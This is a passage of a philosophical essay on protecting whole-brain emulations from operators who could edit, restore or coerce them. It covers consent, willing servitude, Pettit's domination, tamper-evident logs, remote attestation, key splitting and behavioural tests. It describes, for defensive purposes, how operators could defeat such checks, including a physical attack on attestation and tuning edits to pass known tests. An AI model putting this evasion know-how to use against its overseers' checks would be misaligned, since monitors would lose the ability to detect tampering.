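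Suppose one copy signs. The operator selected it only after it had made up its own mind, so it acted as freely as Ana would have if she had happened to sign. But valid consent also requires knowing the important facts. The copy doesn't know that nearly all the others refused, and it may have signed only because of something trivial, such as sleeping well on Thursday. If a hundred doctors examined a woman and 98 advised her against an operation, a surgeon who showed her only the other two letters would not have her informed consent. The refusals are better evidence than the doctors' letters because they come from minds that shared the copy's values and thought about the same contract for a week.

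The operator could tell the copy about the refusals and ask whether it still wants the job. If it says yes, its consent is much better. But the operator could also run a second search, telling each new copy about the first hundred refusals and keeping one that agrees anyway. That copy knows about the first search but not the second, so its consent is open to the same objection.

The operator has done something terrible to the copies that refused, but what he has done depends partly on whether they are one person or many. Shulman says some people would treat deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy made the night before as no worse than waking after a night's drinking and remembering nothing. On that view, the hundred runs are one woman who said no about 98 times, and the operator made her forget each time. Nobody would accept her next answer as consent. If the runs are different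 people, the operator killed about 98 people when they turned down a job. If he had let all the refusers carry on with their lives, he would have done little more than hold a hundred interviews, though he would still owe the signer the truth about them.

The signature also covers less than the firm may want. Suppose the operator makes a thousand working copies from the signer's file. Each copy remembers signing the contract. But if a copy of Ana is wrong to think that it once signed a lease, these copies are wrong to think that they signed the contract, and the firm has only the original person's signature.

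An operator could even use search to get much the same result as an edit. Shulman describes employers who would give different training to thousands or millions of copies, build the next generation from those that did best, and delete the rest. An operator could breed for obedience in the same way. Suppose the operator lets a hundred copies of Ana live through slightly different months, keeps the one that minds commitment least, deletes the rest, makes a hundred copies of the one he kept, and repeats the process. After fifty rounds the dread may be gone. Every copy would have changed only through its own experience, yet the final one could be very like the edited copy. If it was wrong to remove the dread with an edit, removing it this way seems no better, especially since it involves so many deletions.

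### Minds that are glad to serve

An operator would not need most of these methods if he ran minds that wanted to obey him. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that creating such minds can be permissible. Bradley and Saad describe his thought experiment about the Person-o-matic, a machine that makes an artificial person to any specification at the press of a button. In Petersen's view, we may use it to make people who want above all to serve us. Unlike slaves, who are forced to act against their wishes, these servants would be doing what they most wanted. A defender can add that none of them could complain about not being given other ambitions, because a person with other ambitions would have been somebody else.

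This defence doesn't apply to edited copies. The Person-o-matic makes people who never wanted anything but to serve, whereas a copy of Ana starts out with Ana's plans. Editing the copy until it loves to serve would be like what the brainwashers did to Beth, and its later happiness wouldn't excuse the operator. Emma's makers also can't give her the values they want at the start, so they have to train her to have them, and by the time she approves of her treatment she has already been through much of it. Bradley and Saad point out that she can't have consented to the training, because her consent is a result of it.

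That leaves minds that are willing to serve from the beginning, either because somebody designed them that way or because somebody chose a willing person to scan. Adam Bales argues in "Against Willing Servitude" that designing minds with moral status to be willing servants violates their autonomy. What the servant wants matters even though the designers overrode no earlier wishes.

One designed mind might love inspecting bridges, which is useful to the firm, but it would object if the firm told it to sell insurance instead. Like many contented employees, it lives by its own values, which happen to suit other people. Another mind might want to do whatever the firm tells it. It would be equally enthusiastic about inspecting bridges, selling insurance or approving a bridge it knew to be unsafe. This second mind can't govern its life by its own values, because its only value is to let the firm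 decide. Bales's conclusion seems right about the second mind but doubtful about the first.

Petersen could reply that a nun who vows obedience also lets someone else decide, and few people would say she has lost her autonomy. But she has reasons for her vow, such as her love of God, and she could appeal to them if her superior told her to steal. The second mind has no such reasons to appeal to, and if its makers gave it some, so that it served people because it cared about them, it would sometimes have to disobey.

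Chomanski objected to Petersen on other grounds in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019). He concedes that making such servants might do more good than harm, and that on some accounts of autonomy they could be fully autonomous. But he thinks their makers can't design people to be obedient without showing a vice he calls manipulativeness. A defender could compare the makers to the parents who raised their daughter to be incapable of cruelty, but those parents were thinking at least partly of her, while people who order a servant are thinking of themselves. Chomanski may well be right about the makers' character, which would give us a reason not to make servants but wouldn't show that the servants are unfree.

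Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that longs to plunge into the Sun and send back what it learns. It takes enormous pleasure in the mission, knows that its makers gave it this desire, and is glad they did. According to Bradley and Saad, Schwitzgebel and Garza think that making Sun Probe would be wrong if its mission were trivial, because Sun Probe would then lack self-respect. They also think that its makers should give it a chance to reflect on its values and perhaps change them.

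The point about self-respect is a good objection to making a mind that would die to settle a bet, but the opportunity to reflect has more to do with freedom, since a person with a very low opinion of himself can still act freely. Petersen could accept this condition, because a mind that reflects and still wants to serve would have a stronger claim to be doing what it wants. But its makers could design it to always reach the same conclusion, which would make the opportunity worthless. To satisfy Schwitzgebel and Garza, the makers would have to accept a real chance that Sun Probe changes its mind on the way to the Sun, and let it turn back if it does.

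An operator who wants an emulated servant may find it easier to choose one than to design one. Caplan expects employers to copy people with docile personalities. Shulman thinks competition could have a similar effect without anybody intending it. Groups of emulations that accepted deletion for a shared goal would be more productive, so they could outbid other groups for computers and eventually make up most of the population. Hanson thinks these pressures would be weaker. He expects employers to favour people who accept their terms peacefully, but he doesn't think they would need anything like total devotion.

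A man who likes taking orders and agrees to be scanned may have excellent reasons for living as he does, and his copy's willingness to take orders is as much its own as his is. But he can resign if his employer becomes cruel, while the copy can leave only if its operator lets it. The copy may not find this out until it wants to leave.

### Power that nobody uses

The operator of the faithful copy never interfered with it, though he could have done so at any moment. Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why that power might matter. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit considers a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. Pettit thinks it is absurd to call this slave free while his master stays kind, as we would have to if freedom meant only that nobody interferes. The slave does as he likes only because the master allows it, and he has to keep an eye on the master's mood. Pettit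 calls this domination. One person dominates another if he has the power, whether or not he uses it, to interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to take the other's interests or opinions into account.

Someone can interfere with a person without dominating them. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. They interfered with him, but on his own instructions. Likewise, if Ana's copy asks a technician to pause it every night and can cancel the arrangement, the technician isn't dominating it.

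Pettit also explains why a servant's happiness doesn't settle whether it is free. He builds on Isaiah Berlin's point that a prisoner can't free himself by ceasing to want to leave his cell. Pettit adds that the prisoner can't free himself by charming the guard into leaving the door open either, because he would still need the guard's permission. Making a willing servant is like changing what the prisoner wants. The operator may never have to stop the servant, but only because it never wants to do anything he would forbid.

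Critics such as Matthew Kramer think freedom depends on how likely interference is. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could enslave a nearby village but would much rather live alone in the hills. The villagers don't have to flatter him, and it seems odd to call them unfree. A copy with a scrupulous operator may be in a similar position. If it lives for fifty years exactly as it wants to, we can't deny that its values governed its life.

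But an operator is less reliable than the giant. Companies change owners, employees with the passwords get angry, and thieves steal files. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody would start to misuse the power, the chance of misuse within a century would be about 63%, and an emulation might live much longer than that. So even on Kramer's view, a copy would have less freedom than Ana unless its operator and everyone who might replace him were very trustworthy. The copy can't easily tell whether its operator is trustworthy, because he controls what it knows about him.

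Another objection is that Pettit's definition makes everyone unfree. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a large enough group of citizens could always gang up on any one of their neighbours, whatever the law says. Pettit can answer that people who haven't organised themselves don't yet have power over anybody. The operator only has to type a command, while Ana's neighbours would have to find each other, agree on a plan and risk prison.

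An operator dominates an emulation when he can interfere with it as he pleases and get away with it, which isn't true of every emulation that runs on someone else's machine. A patient on a ventilator depends on the hospital's equipment, and a nurse could switch it off. But other staff would notice, there would be an inquest, and the nurse would probably go to prison. Because of these constraints, we don't usually say that nurses dominate their patients.

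An operator could get away with a great deal, because restoring a copy from Monday's file would leave it thinking it was still Monday, without the evidence that a murdered patient's body provides. A law against restoring copies would barely restrain him if nobody could tell that he had broken it. Pettit's description therefore fits even the faithful copy that he has never touched, unless something outside his control stops or exposes him. The copy's refusal was as free as Ana's, because nobody interfered with its decision. But like the prisoner who refused to help with a letter, it can have free will in a decision without having much autonomy over its life.

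Domination also comes in degrees. An operator who can cut the power but can't read or alter the copy's files dominates it much less than one who can do all three. Ana could be in a position similar to the copy's if she lived in a country where the law let her husband lock her up. As things are, she can turn down the contract and know that her refusal will still stand on Monday.

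## What protection against outside manipulation would require

Like a patient on a ventilator, an emulated person needs to be protected by other people who would notice any harm and investigate it. Chomanski argues that the vulnerability of emulations is mostly a question of institutional design, and less of the personal ethics of whoever builds the emulations.

### Institutions that might protect emulations

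Chomanski borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, can get it only from him, and he can withhold it if he likes. Ana's copy is vulnerable to its operator in this sense, because it needs computing time and only he supplies it. Chomanski adds that vulnerability comes in degrees. The copy would be less vulnerable if several independent suppliers could run it, or if the operator could refuse only under certain conditions.

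Chomanski then imagines a genie who makes an offer to a man called Balthasar. If Balthasar accepts, a frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop will grow into a person with a good chance of a decent life. But that person's body will contain an indestructible device that only Balthasar can use to change their moods, personality and intelligence, or to kill them. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept in a world where everyone always does what justice requires, but must refuse in a world where people enjoy cruelty. The device is the same in both worlds, so whether we may make somebody this vulnerable depends on what we can expect others to do with their power. Pettit would probably say that the person is unfree even in the just world, but Chomanski is asking only whether it is permissible to create them.

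Real people fall somewhere between the two worlds. Chomanski concludes that institutions have to give people selfish reasons to protect emulations, and that this applies to officials as much as to scientists.

Chomanski thinks most of the obvious proposals fail this test. A government could license people to make emulations, but anyone with money at stake would try to influence who got a licence. It could monitor operators and punish abuse, as child protection services do with parents, but he cites studies in which mandatory reporting and official investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Ethics boards could vet research on emulations, but he finds little solid evidence that such boards protect the people in medical studies. Sandberg suggests giving emulations ownership or legal protection of their hardware, along with encryption and tamper-resistant machines. Chomanski replies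 that the people enforcing these protections would be as fallible as the people they were meant to restrain. He also doubts that voters would know or care enough about emulations to challenge bad rules.

Chomanski prefers to protect emulations through competition. If emulations can earn money, they can pay agencies to protect them. An agency that protected them badly would lose customers, and its rivals would have a reason to look for emulations in trouble. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes.

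But an emulation can hire an agency only if it knows it needs one, can contact it, and can leave its present host. An operator who controls everything the copy sees could pretend to be the agency. Ana could partly solve this by hiring an agency before the scan and telling it to check on her copy. Chomanski suggests such contracts in case a person survives as her emulation, but Ana could want one even if the copy isn't her, just as people buy insurance for their children. An emulation that earns barely enough to pay for its computing time couldn't afford an agency. The agencies would also need a legal right to inspect operators' machines, so they couldn't replace public institutions.

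Chomanski's reply to Sandberg seems too quick, because safeguards for emulations can work with fallible people if abuse would require several of them to cooperate. Similarly, a bank that requires two employees to open its safe assumes only that they are unlikely to steal together, not that either is honest.

### Six requirements

The methods an operator could use to control an emulation suggest at least six requirements:

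1. Nobody edits an emulation unless it understood the edit and agreed to it beforehand.
2. There is a record of every run, pause, copy and restoration.
3. An operator can't keep repeating a run until he gets the answer he wants.
4. The emulation has truthful access to the outside world.
5. It can move to another host.
6. Somebody can go to court on its behalf.

An operator could evade the consent requirement by editing the file before starting the copy, when the copy can't be asked. The simplest remedy is to require the operator to start the copy unedited and then ask for its consent. The copy should also be able to discuss the edit with someone the operator didn't choose, because the operator could sway its decision by controlling whom it meets, for example by spending a month showing it only people who love their long-term jobs.

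Ana's objection to losing her dread may be too strict a test of an edit, and the edited copy's gratitude may be too lenient. A trial would help with both. The operator could remove the dread for a month, put it back, and then ask the copy what it wants. The copy would have the dread again, but it would also remember life without it. This wouldn't work for every edit, because some might be hard to reverse. A copy without dread might also do something during that month that it couldn't undo.

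The limit on repeated runs has to allow for accidents. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect hosts to keep backups in case disaster strikes a data centre. The same backups that could rescue Ana's copy after a fire would also let an operator abuse it by restoring an earlier version because it refused a contract. A reasonable rule would let an operator restore a copy only after a real loss, and would require the operator to tell the copy what happened in the missing days, including any offers it refused.

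The copy can have truthful access and still enjoy a simulated garden, as long as it knows the garden is simulated. It also needs at least one communication channel to the outside that the operator can't read or alter.

Moving to another host may be difficult even if the operator is willing. Linssen and Koene think it would usually be possible if the two hosts use similar models, but an emulation built around one company's special chips might be unable to move. The old host also has to stop running its copy. Otherwise one copy leaves while another, which remembers asking to leave, stays behind.

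### Why an emulation can't check for itself

Suppose Ana's copy wonders on Friday whether anyone has edited it since Monday. It can't rely on its memory or its friends, because the operator can fake both. It could ask an outsider to send a message with a digital signature, a code that only the sender can produce but anyone can check. But to check it, the copy would have to remember what the right signature looks like, do a calculation, and notice the result, and the operator can interfere with each of these steps.

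A copy could not reliably detect manipulation by an operator with complete control, however clever its method. It might lose its dread of commitment because it spent three happy years in a long-term job, or because the operator deleted the dread and added memories of three such years. If the operator makes these changes perfectly, the copy ends up in exactly the same state either way. Its conclusions about its past depend on that state, so it will reach the same conclusion in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

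Real operators would make mistakes, and a copy might catch an operator who could edit its values but not its memories. Like the copy, Ana can't prove that nobody has tampered with her mind. But she has no reason to suspect tampering, because nobody has the means to do it, whereas the copy knows that its operator does.

Checks for tampering have to involve outsiders whom the operator doesn't control. These inspectors can't completely reassure the copy, because anything they tell it arrives through the operator's machine. But they can still protect it, just as a health inspector who closes a dirty kitchen protects diners from food poisoning even if they never hear about it. An inspector who finds signs of tampering can take the operator to court whether or not the copy knows.

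The outsiders can't rely on the copy's own word either, so they need evidence that the operator can't forge.

### Records the operator can't rewrite

A good log of what happens to an emulation relies on hash functions. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

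Each time the operator starts, pauses, copies or restores the emulation, his machine adds an entry to the log. The entry contains the time, a description of the event, the fingerprint of the previous entry, and a digital signature. If he later deletes the entry for Tuesday's restoration, Wednesday's entry will contain a fingerprint that matches no entry in the log. He could hide the deletion by rewriting and re-signing every later entry, so the machine sends the latest fingerprint to several outsiders every few minutes. A rewritten log won't match the fingerprints they already have.

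Keeping such a log takes few resources, and web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch false website certificates. But the log can't reveal unrecorded events, such as the operator taking the emulation's file to another machine and running it there.

To close this gap, outsiders need to know what software the operator's machine is running. Some processors can prove this through a procedure called remote attestation:

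1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key for signing messages.
2. When the chip loads a program, it calculates the program's fingerprint.
3. An outsider sends the chip a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint together with the random number.
5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program that independent experts have approved.

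The approved program would record every pause and restoration and refuse unauthorised edits. If the emulation's file is encrypted and outsiders release the key only to a chip that passes this check, a stolen file is useless on any other machine.

Preventing the operator from restoring an old version takes a further precaution, because Monday's file is genuine. The program could number each saved version, and the outsiders could release the key only for the latest one. They could also release it only once per version, which would stop the operator from starting a hundred copies. But if the outsiders went offline, the emulation might not be able to restart after a power cut.

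Remote attestation is already available on rented servers, but an operator with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix announced an attack named TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they intercepted the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted keys that let them forge the chip's proofs. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against someone who can physically tamper with the machine, and an emulation's operator usually can. Today's chips would therefore have to be kept in a building that the operator couldn't enter alone.

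### Encryption and shared keys

A computer can also work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose Ana wants a stranger to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. She adds 100 to the first and 200 to the second, and sends him 105 and 207. He sends back 312, and she subtracts 300 to get 12. Fully homomorphic encryption does something similar, but it handles multiplication as well as addition. Any computation can be built from those two operations, so an operator could in principle run a whole emulation on its own computers while seeing only scrambled numbers.

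Calculating with scrambled numbers is very slow because each step adds noise, which the computer has to keep removing before it ruins the answer. Ordinary processors typically take thousands of times longer than they would without encryption, and sometimes much longer than that. The brain-sized simulation at Fudan University ran at 1/120th of natural speed without encryption. If encryption made it another thousand times slower, Ana's week with the contract would take about 2,300 years. Several companies are developing chips to speed up these calculations, but the chips would have to be far faster than ordinary processors before an encrypted emulation could hold a conversation.

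Encryption of this kind also protects privacy better than it protects character. In the example, the stranger could add 10 to his answer, and Ana would end up with 22 without knowing why. An operator who knew which numbers represented the dread could halve them without being able to read them. To stop him, outsiders would need a separate proof that he had done the right calculation, which would slow the computation even more. Even then, he could pause or delete the copy.

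Whatever kind of encryption an emulation uses, somebody has to hold the key. If the key is divided among several people, no one of them has to be trusted with all of it. Suppose the key is the number 7. Ana draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives one point on it to each of three trustees: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One trustee alone can't find the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and slightly different arithmetic. Ana can require three trustees out of five, or any other combination, by using a curve instead of a line.

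If each of five trustees has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and they are corrupt independently of one another, the chance that at least three are corrupt is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

This is less than 1%, compared with 10% for a single trustee. If each trustee has a 10% chance of losing their share, the chance of losing the key permanently is the same, because nobody can recover it once three shares are gone. The result depends heavily on the trustees being independent of each other, and five employees of the operator would be little better than one. Chomanski mentions that a person can be less vulnerable if the people she depends on are opposed to each other, so a sensible group might include a rival host, a court officer and a friend of Ana's.

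### Looking for signs of tampering

Outsiders could also check the emulation itself by rerunning a past period, if the log contains its starting state, its random seed and everything it saw and heard. If the second run ends in a different state from the first, something interfered with one of them. Comparing the emulation's file with last week's wouldn't be enough, because learning also changes the file.

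Outsiders could check the week by rerunning only part of it. Suppose the log contains a fingerprint of the copy's state at the end of every minute, and they rerun a random 1% of the minutes. They would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching an operator who steered the copy by damping its dread in 300 different minutes, but only a 1% chance of catching one who made a single edit within one minute. The check wouldn't detect lies, because a false letter from a friend would be in the log along with everything else the copy read.

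Rerunning a minute of the copy's life also raises a moral problem. If the copy is conscious, each rerun makes somebody live through that minute and then perhaps stop existing. This may not matter much if the minute is dull, but the outsiders might pick one in which the copy was terrified.

Behavioural tests avoid that problem because they are given to the emulation that is already running. Linssen and Koene describe many that psychologists use on people. In the N-back task, a person watches a series of letters and responds when the current letter matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. In the Stroop test, a person names the ink colour of a printed word, which may itself be the name of a different colour. Other tests cover planning, language, social understanding and personal memories. Linssen and Koene want to use them to measure how closely an emulation matches the original person,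 not how well it performs, so if Ana were dyslexic, a good copy of her should be dyslexic too.

The same method could compare a copy with its earlier self. Every few months, outsiders might ask the copy how it would respond to various imaginary contracts. If it suddenly became much keener on long ones, they would have reason to check the log.

Linssen and Koene say there is no agreed set of these tests, and that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient for showing that an emulation is faithful. They also expect uploading to change people's personality, needs and goals, so they suggest doing the first tests immediately afterwards. Some tests may also give false alarms by chance. If outsiders ask an unchanged emulation a hundred questions, and each has a one in twenty chance of wrongly suggesting a change, they should expect about five false alarms.

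A real change in the copy isn't proof of tampering, since a good year could also have changed it. A copy that shows no change may still have been tampered with, because an operator who knew the questions could try out edits on test copies until he found one that passed the tests and still made the copy sign the contract. The outsiders would therefore have to keep some of their questions secret. The operator could also choose an edit that fits the copy's character so well that it looks like ordinary growth, which was the problem with relying on Sekatskaya's coherence condition.

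### Whether existing law would help

Human rights law already protects people's minds. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees freedom of thought. Governments may sometimes restrict how people act on their beliefs, but not the beliefs themselves. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a right to mental integrity. These documents mainly bind governments, though complying may require them to restrain private companies. A government that secretly removed Ana's dread of commitment would have little defence.

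It is much less clear that they protect her copy. The Covenant gives freedom of thought to "everyone", but its preamble bases its rights on the dignity of the human person. The American Convention on Human Rights defines a person as "every human being". A lawyer could argue that a mind with Ana's memories and values is a human being in the sense that matters, but the people who wrote the treaties were not thinking of software, and no court has had to consider the argument.

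Chile has gone further than most countries in protecting brains. In 2021 it amended its constitution to protect what ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights* translates as "brain activity and information derived from it". Guido Girardi, a former senator who had proposed the reform, then sued Emotiv, an American company that makes a brain-scanning headset. In August 2023 the Supreme Court found in his favour. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, it held that storing and commercialising his brain data violated his physical and psychic integrity as well as his privacy. Asher-Schapiro and Baptista's *Hands off my brainwaves* calls the decision unanimous and the first of its kind. The Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to ensure the headset complied with the law.

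Under this reform, Ana would have a good claim to control the recordings of her brain activity. Her claim to control a map of her brain's wiring would be more doubtful, because the map shows structure and not activity. Stanford Law School also points out that the constitution doesn't settle how far protection extends to what software produces from brain data, such as a score or a profile. An emulation would be an extreme example of this.

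But if the law treats the copy as information about Ana, the rights belong to her. She could then ask for deletion, which is what Girardi got. Deletion was a good remedy for him because he didn't want a company to keep his data, but it would kill the copy. To protect the copy from Ana as well as from the operator, a court would have to recognise it as a person with a claim of its own. Chile's civil code makes that difficult, because it defines persons as individuals of the human species.

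UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Inside Privacy describes it as a framework that covers products from design to disposal, but notes that it isn't legally binding. *The Ethics of Neurotechnology*, a brochure from the UK National Commission for UNESCO, describes neurotechnologies as tools that can measure, analyse or influence the human nervous system. A machine that scans Ana's brain fits this description. A program that edits her copy probably doesn't, unless a model of a human nervous system counts as one. So the recommendation would cover the making of an emulation much better than its treatment afterwards.

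Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four that have passed laws against legal personhood for AI, among twelve where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. None of the four laws mentions emulations, so we have to look at the wording:

| State | Year | What the law excludes | Would it cover an emulation? |
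|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Artificial intelligence and inanimate objects, among others | Probably |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Artificial intelligence and inanimate objects, among others | Probably |
| Utah | 2024 | Artificial intelligence and inanimate objects, among others | Probably |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, hardware and any type of machine | Almost certainly |

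Idaho's law, as reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), makes an exception for corporations and other bodies that the state already recognised, but no similar exception would help an emulation. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* changes the definition of "person". In Utah, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), neither courts nor the legislature may recognise legal personhood in an AI. The Utah law defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens* but doesn't define "artificial intelligence". A lawyer could therefore argue that Ana's copy isn't artificial intelligence, because its intelligence is hers and only the hardware is artificial, though a judge might well answer that the copy is an inanimate object. Tennessee's law leaves no room for the lawyer's argument, because its list of things that aren't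 persons includes any "software program". The Tennessee bill dates from 2025 and became law in April 2026, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that laws of this kind close the question permanently. That is a little exaggerated, since legislators can repeal them, but until they do, judges can't respond to new evidence. AI Frontiers also argues that the main effect of these laws is to stop judges from recognising AI persons.

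These laws respond to reasonable worries. AI Frontiers says that a company could create huge numbers of digital persons and, if they had the vote, gain great political power. Emulations make this worry acute, because a candidate could scan one loyal supporter and run a million copies. AI Frontiers also mentions the danger that a powerful AI would use property rights to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. But these are objections to voting and property rights in particular. Children can't vote or manage large fortunes, but the law still forbids people to hurt them. A state could likewise deny emulations the vote while forbidding operators to edit them without consent.

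The law might protect emulations without calling them persons. American states forbid cruelty to animals and let people set up trusts for their pets, which a court can appoint someone to enforce. Ana could try something similar by putting money and hardware in a trust for her copy and giving a friend the power to sue the trustees. Chomanski suggests letting people sue on behalf of emulated animals, which couldn't hire a protection agency, and keep part of the damages. He admits this might tempt someone to let the abuse continue until it was worth suing over. The same scheme could help a humanlike emulation whose operator keeps it from complaining.

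A trust would be a poor substitute for personhood, though. It would protect the copy only because Ana arranged it, and only in the ways she thought of. If the copy disagreed with the trustees about its own life, it would have no legal standing to challenge them.

### When outsiders should have access

Strong protection could also keep out people with good reasons to get in. If nobody could ever open an emulation's files, a doctor could not examine or treat it.

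Repairs are the easiest case. If a memory chip is failing, a technician can move the copy to a new machine without reading its thoughts. If part of the model goes wrong, the copy can usually consent to treatment. When it is too confused to consent, the people treating it should try to return it to how it was, using its earlier test results as a guide. They shouldn't make it more cheerful or cooperative than it was before. The copy could also leave instructions in advance, as Ulysses did when he told his sailors to keep him tied to the mast.

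A request to die needs more care. Linssen and Koene imagine an emulation that is suffering and asks its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. The operator may have caused the suffering, or edited the emulation to make the request. Someone independent of the operator should therefore talk to the emulation and examine the log before anything irreversible happens.

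Criminal investigators will want access too. If the police suspect Ana's copy of taking bribes, a court could let them see its messages and payments, as it could if they suspected Ana. Reading the copy's memories is a much greater intrusion and hard to reconcile with freedom of thought. It would also expose Ana, since the copy shares her memories from before the scan, including what her friends told her. Investigators also shouldn't run extra copies for questioning. They could try a different lie on each copy until one worked, and they would be creating people in order to deceive them.

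Many people would still let the police search a copy's memories to find a bomb it had hidden, and it would be hard to tell the victims' families that a thought was too private to read. But nobody can find the right memory without reading others, and governments often extend emergency powers to less urgent cases. A society that allows such searches should confine them to immediate threats to life and ban the use of what investigators learn for any other purpose.

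Public safety may also require someone to stop an emulation, for instance if it is attacking other computers or making thousands of copies of itself. Disconnecting it from the network will often be enough, and pausing it will work in almost every other case. Neither changes its character, so there is little excuse for editing its mind in an emergency. A long pause is still a form of imprisonment, so it needs a time limit.

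Divided keys could make these exceptions harder to abuse. Anyone who wanted access would apply to a court and specify which files they needed, why and for how long. An advocate whom the operator neither chose nor paid would argue the emulation's side. If the court agreed, the trustees would release the key for that purpose only, and the log would record what happened. The emulation would learn of the access afterwards and could challenge the decision. In an emergency, one trustee might be allowed to pause the copy immediately, but not to read or edit it, and a court would review the pause within a day or two.

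Any access route for doctors and police could also let in criminals. Linssen and Koene describe a computer virus that tortures an emulation until somebody pays a ransom, and they doubt that security will ever stay ahead of attackers for good. A government might also order every trustee in its territory to hand over their share. Ana could guard against that by choosing trustees in several countries, but then a doctor might have to wait while the trustees checked one another's paperwork. She might reasonably accept the delay, because her copy can recover more easily from a pause than from an edit it doesn't know about.
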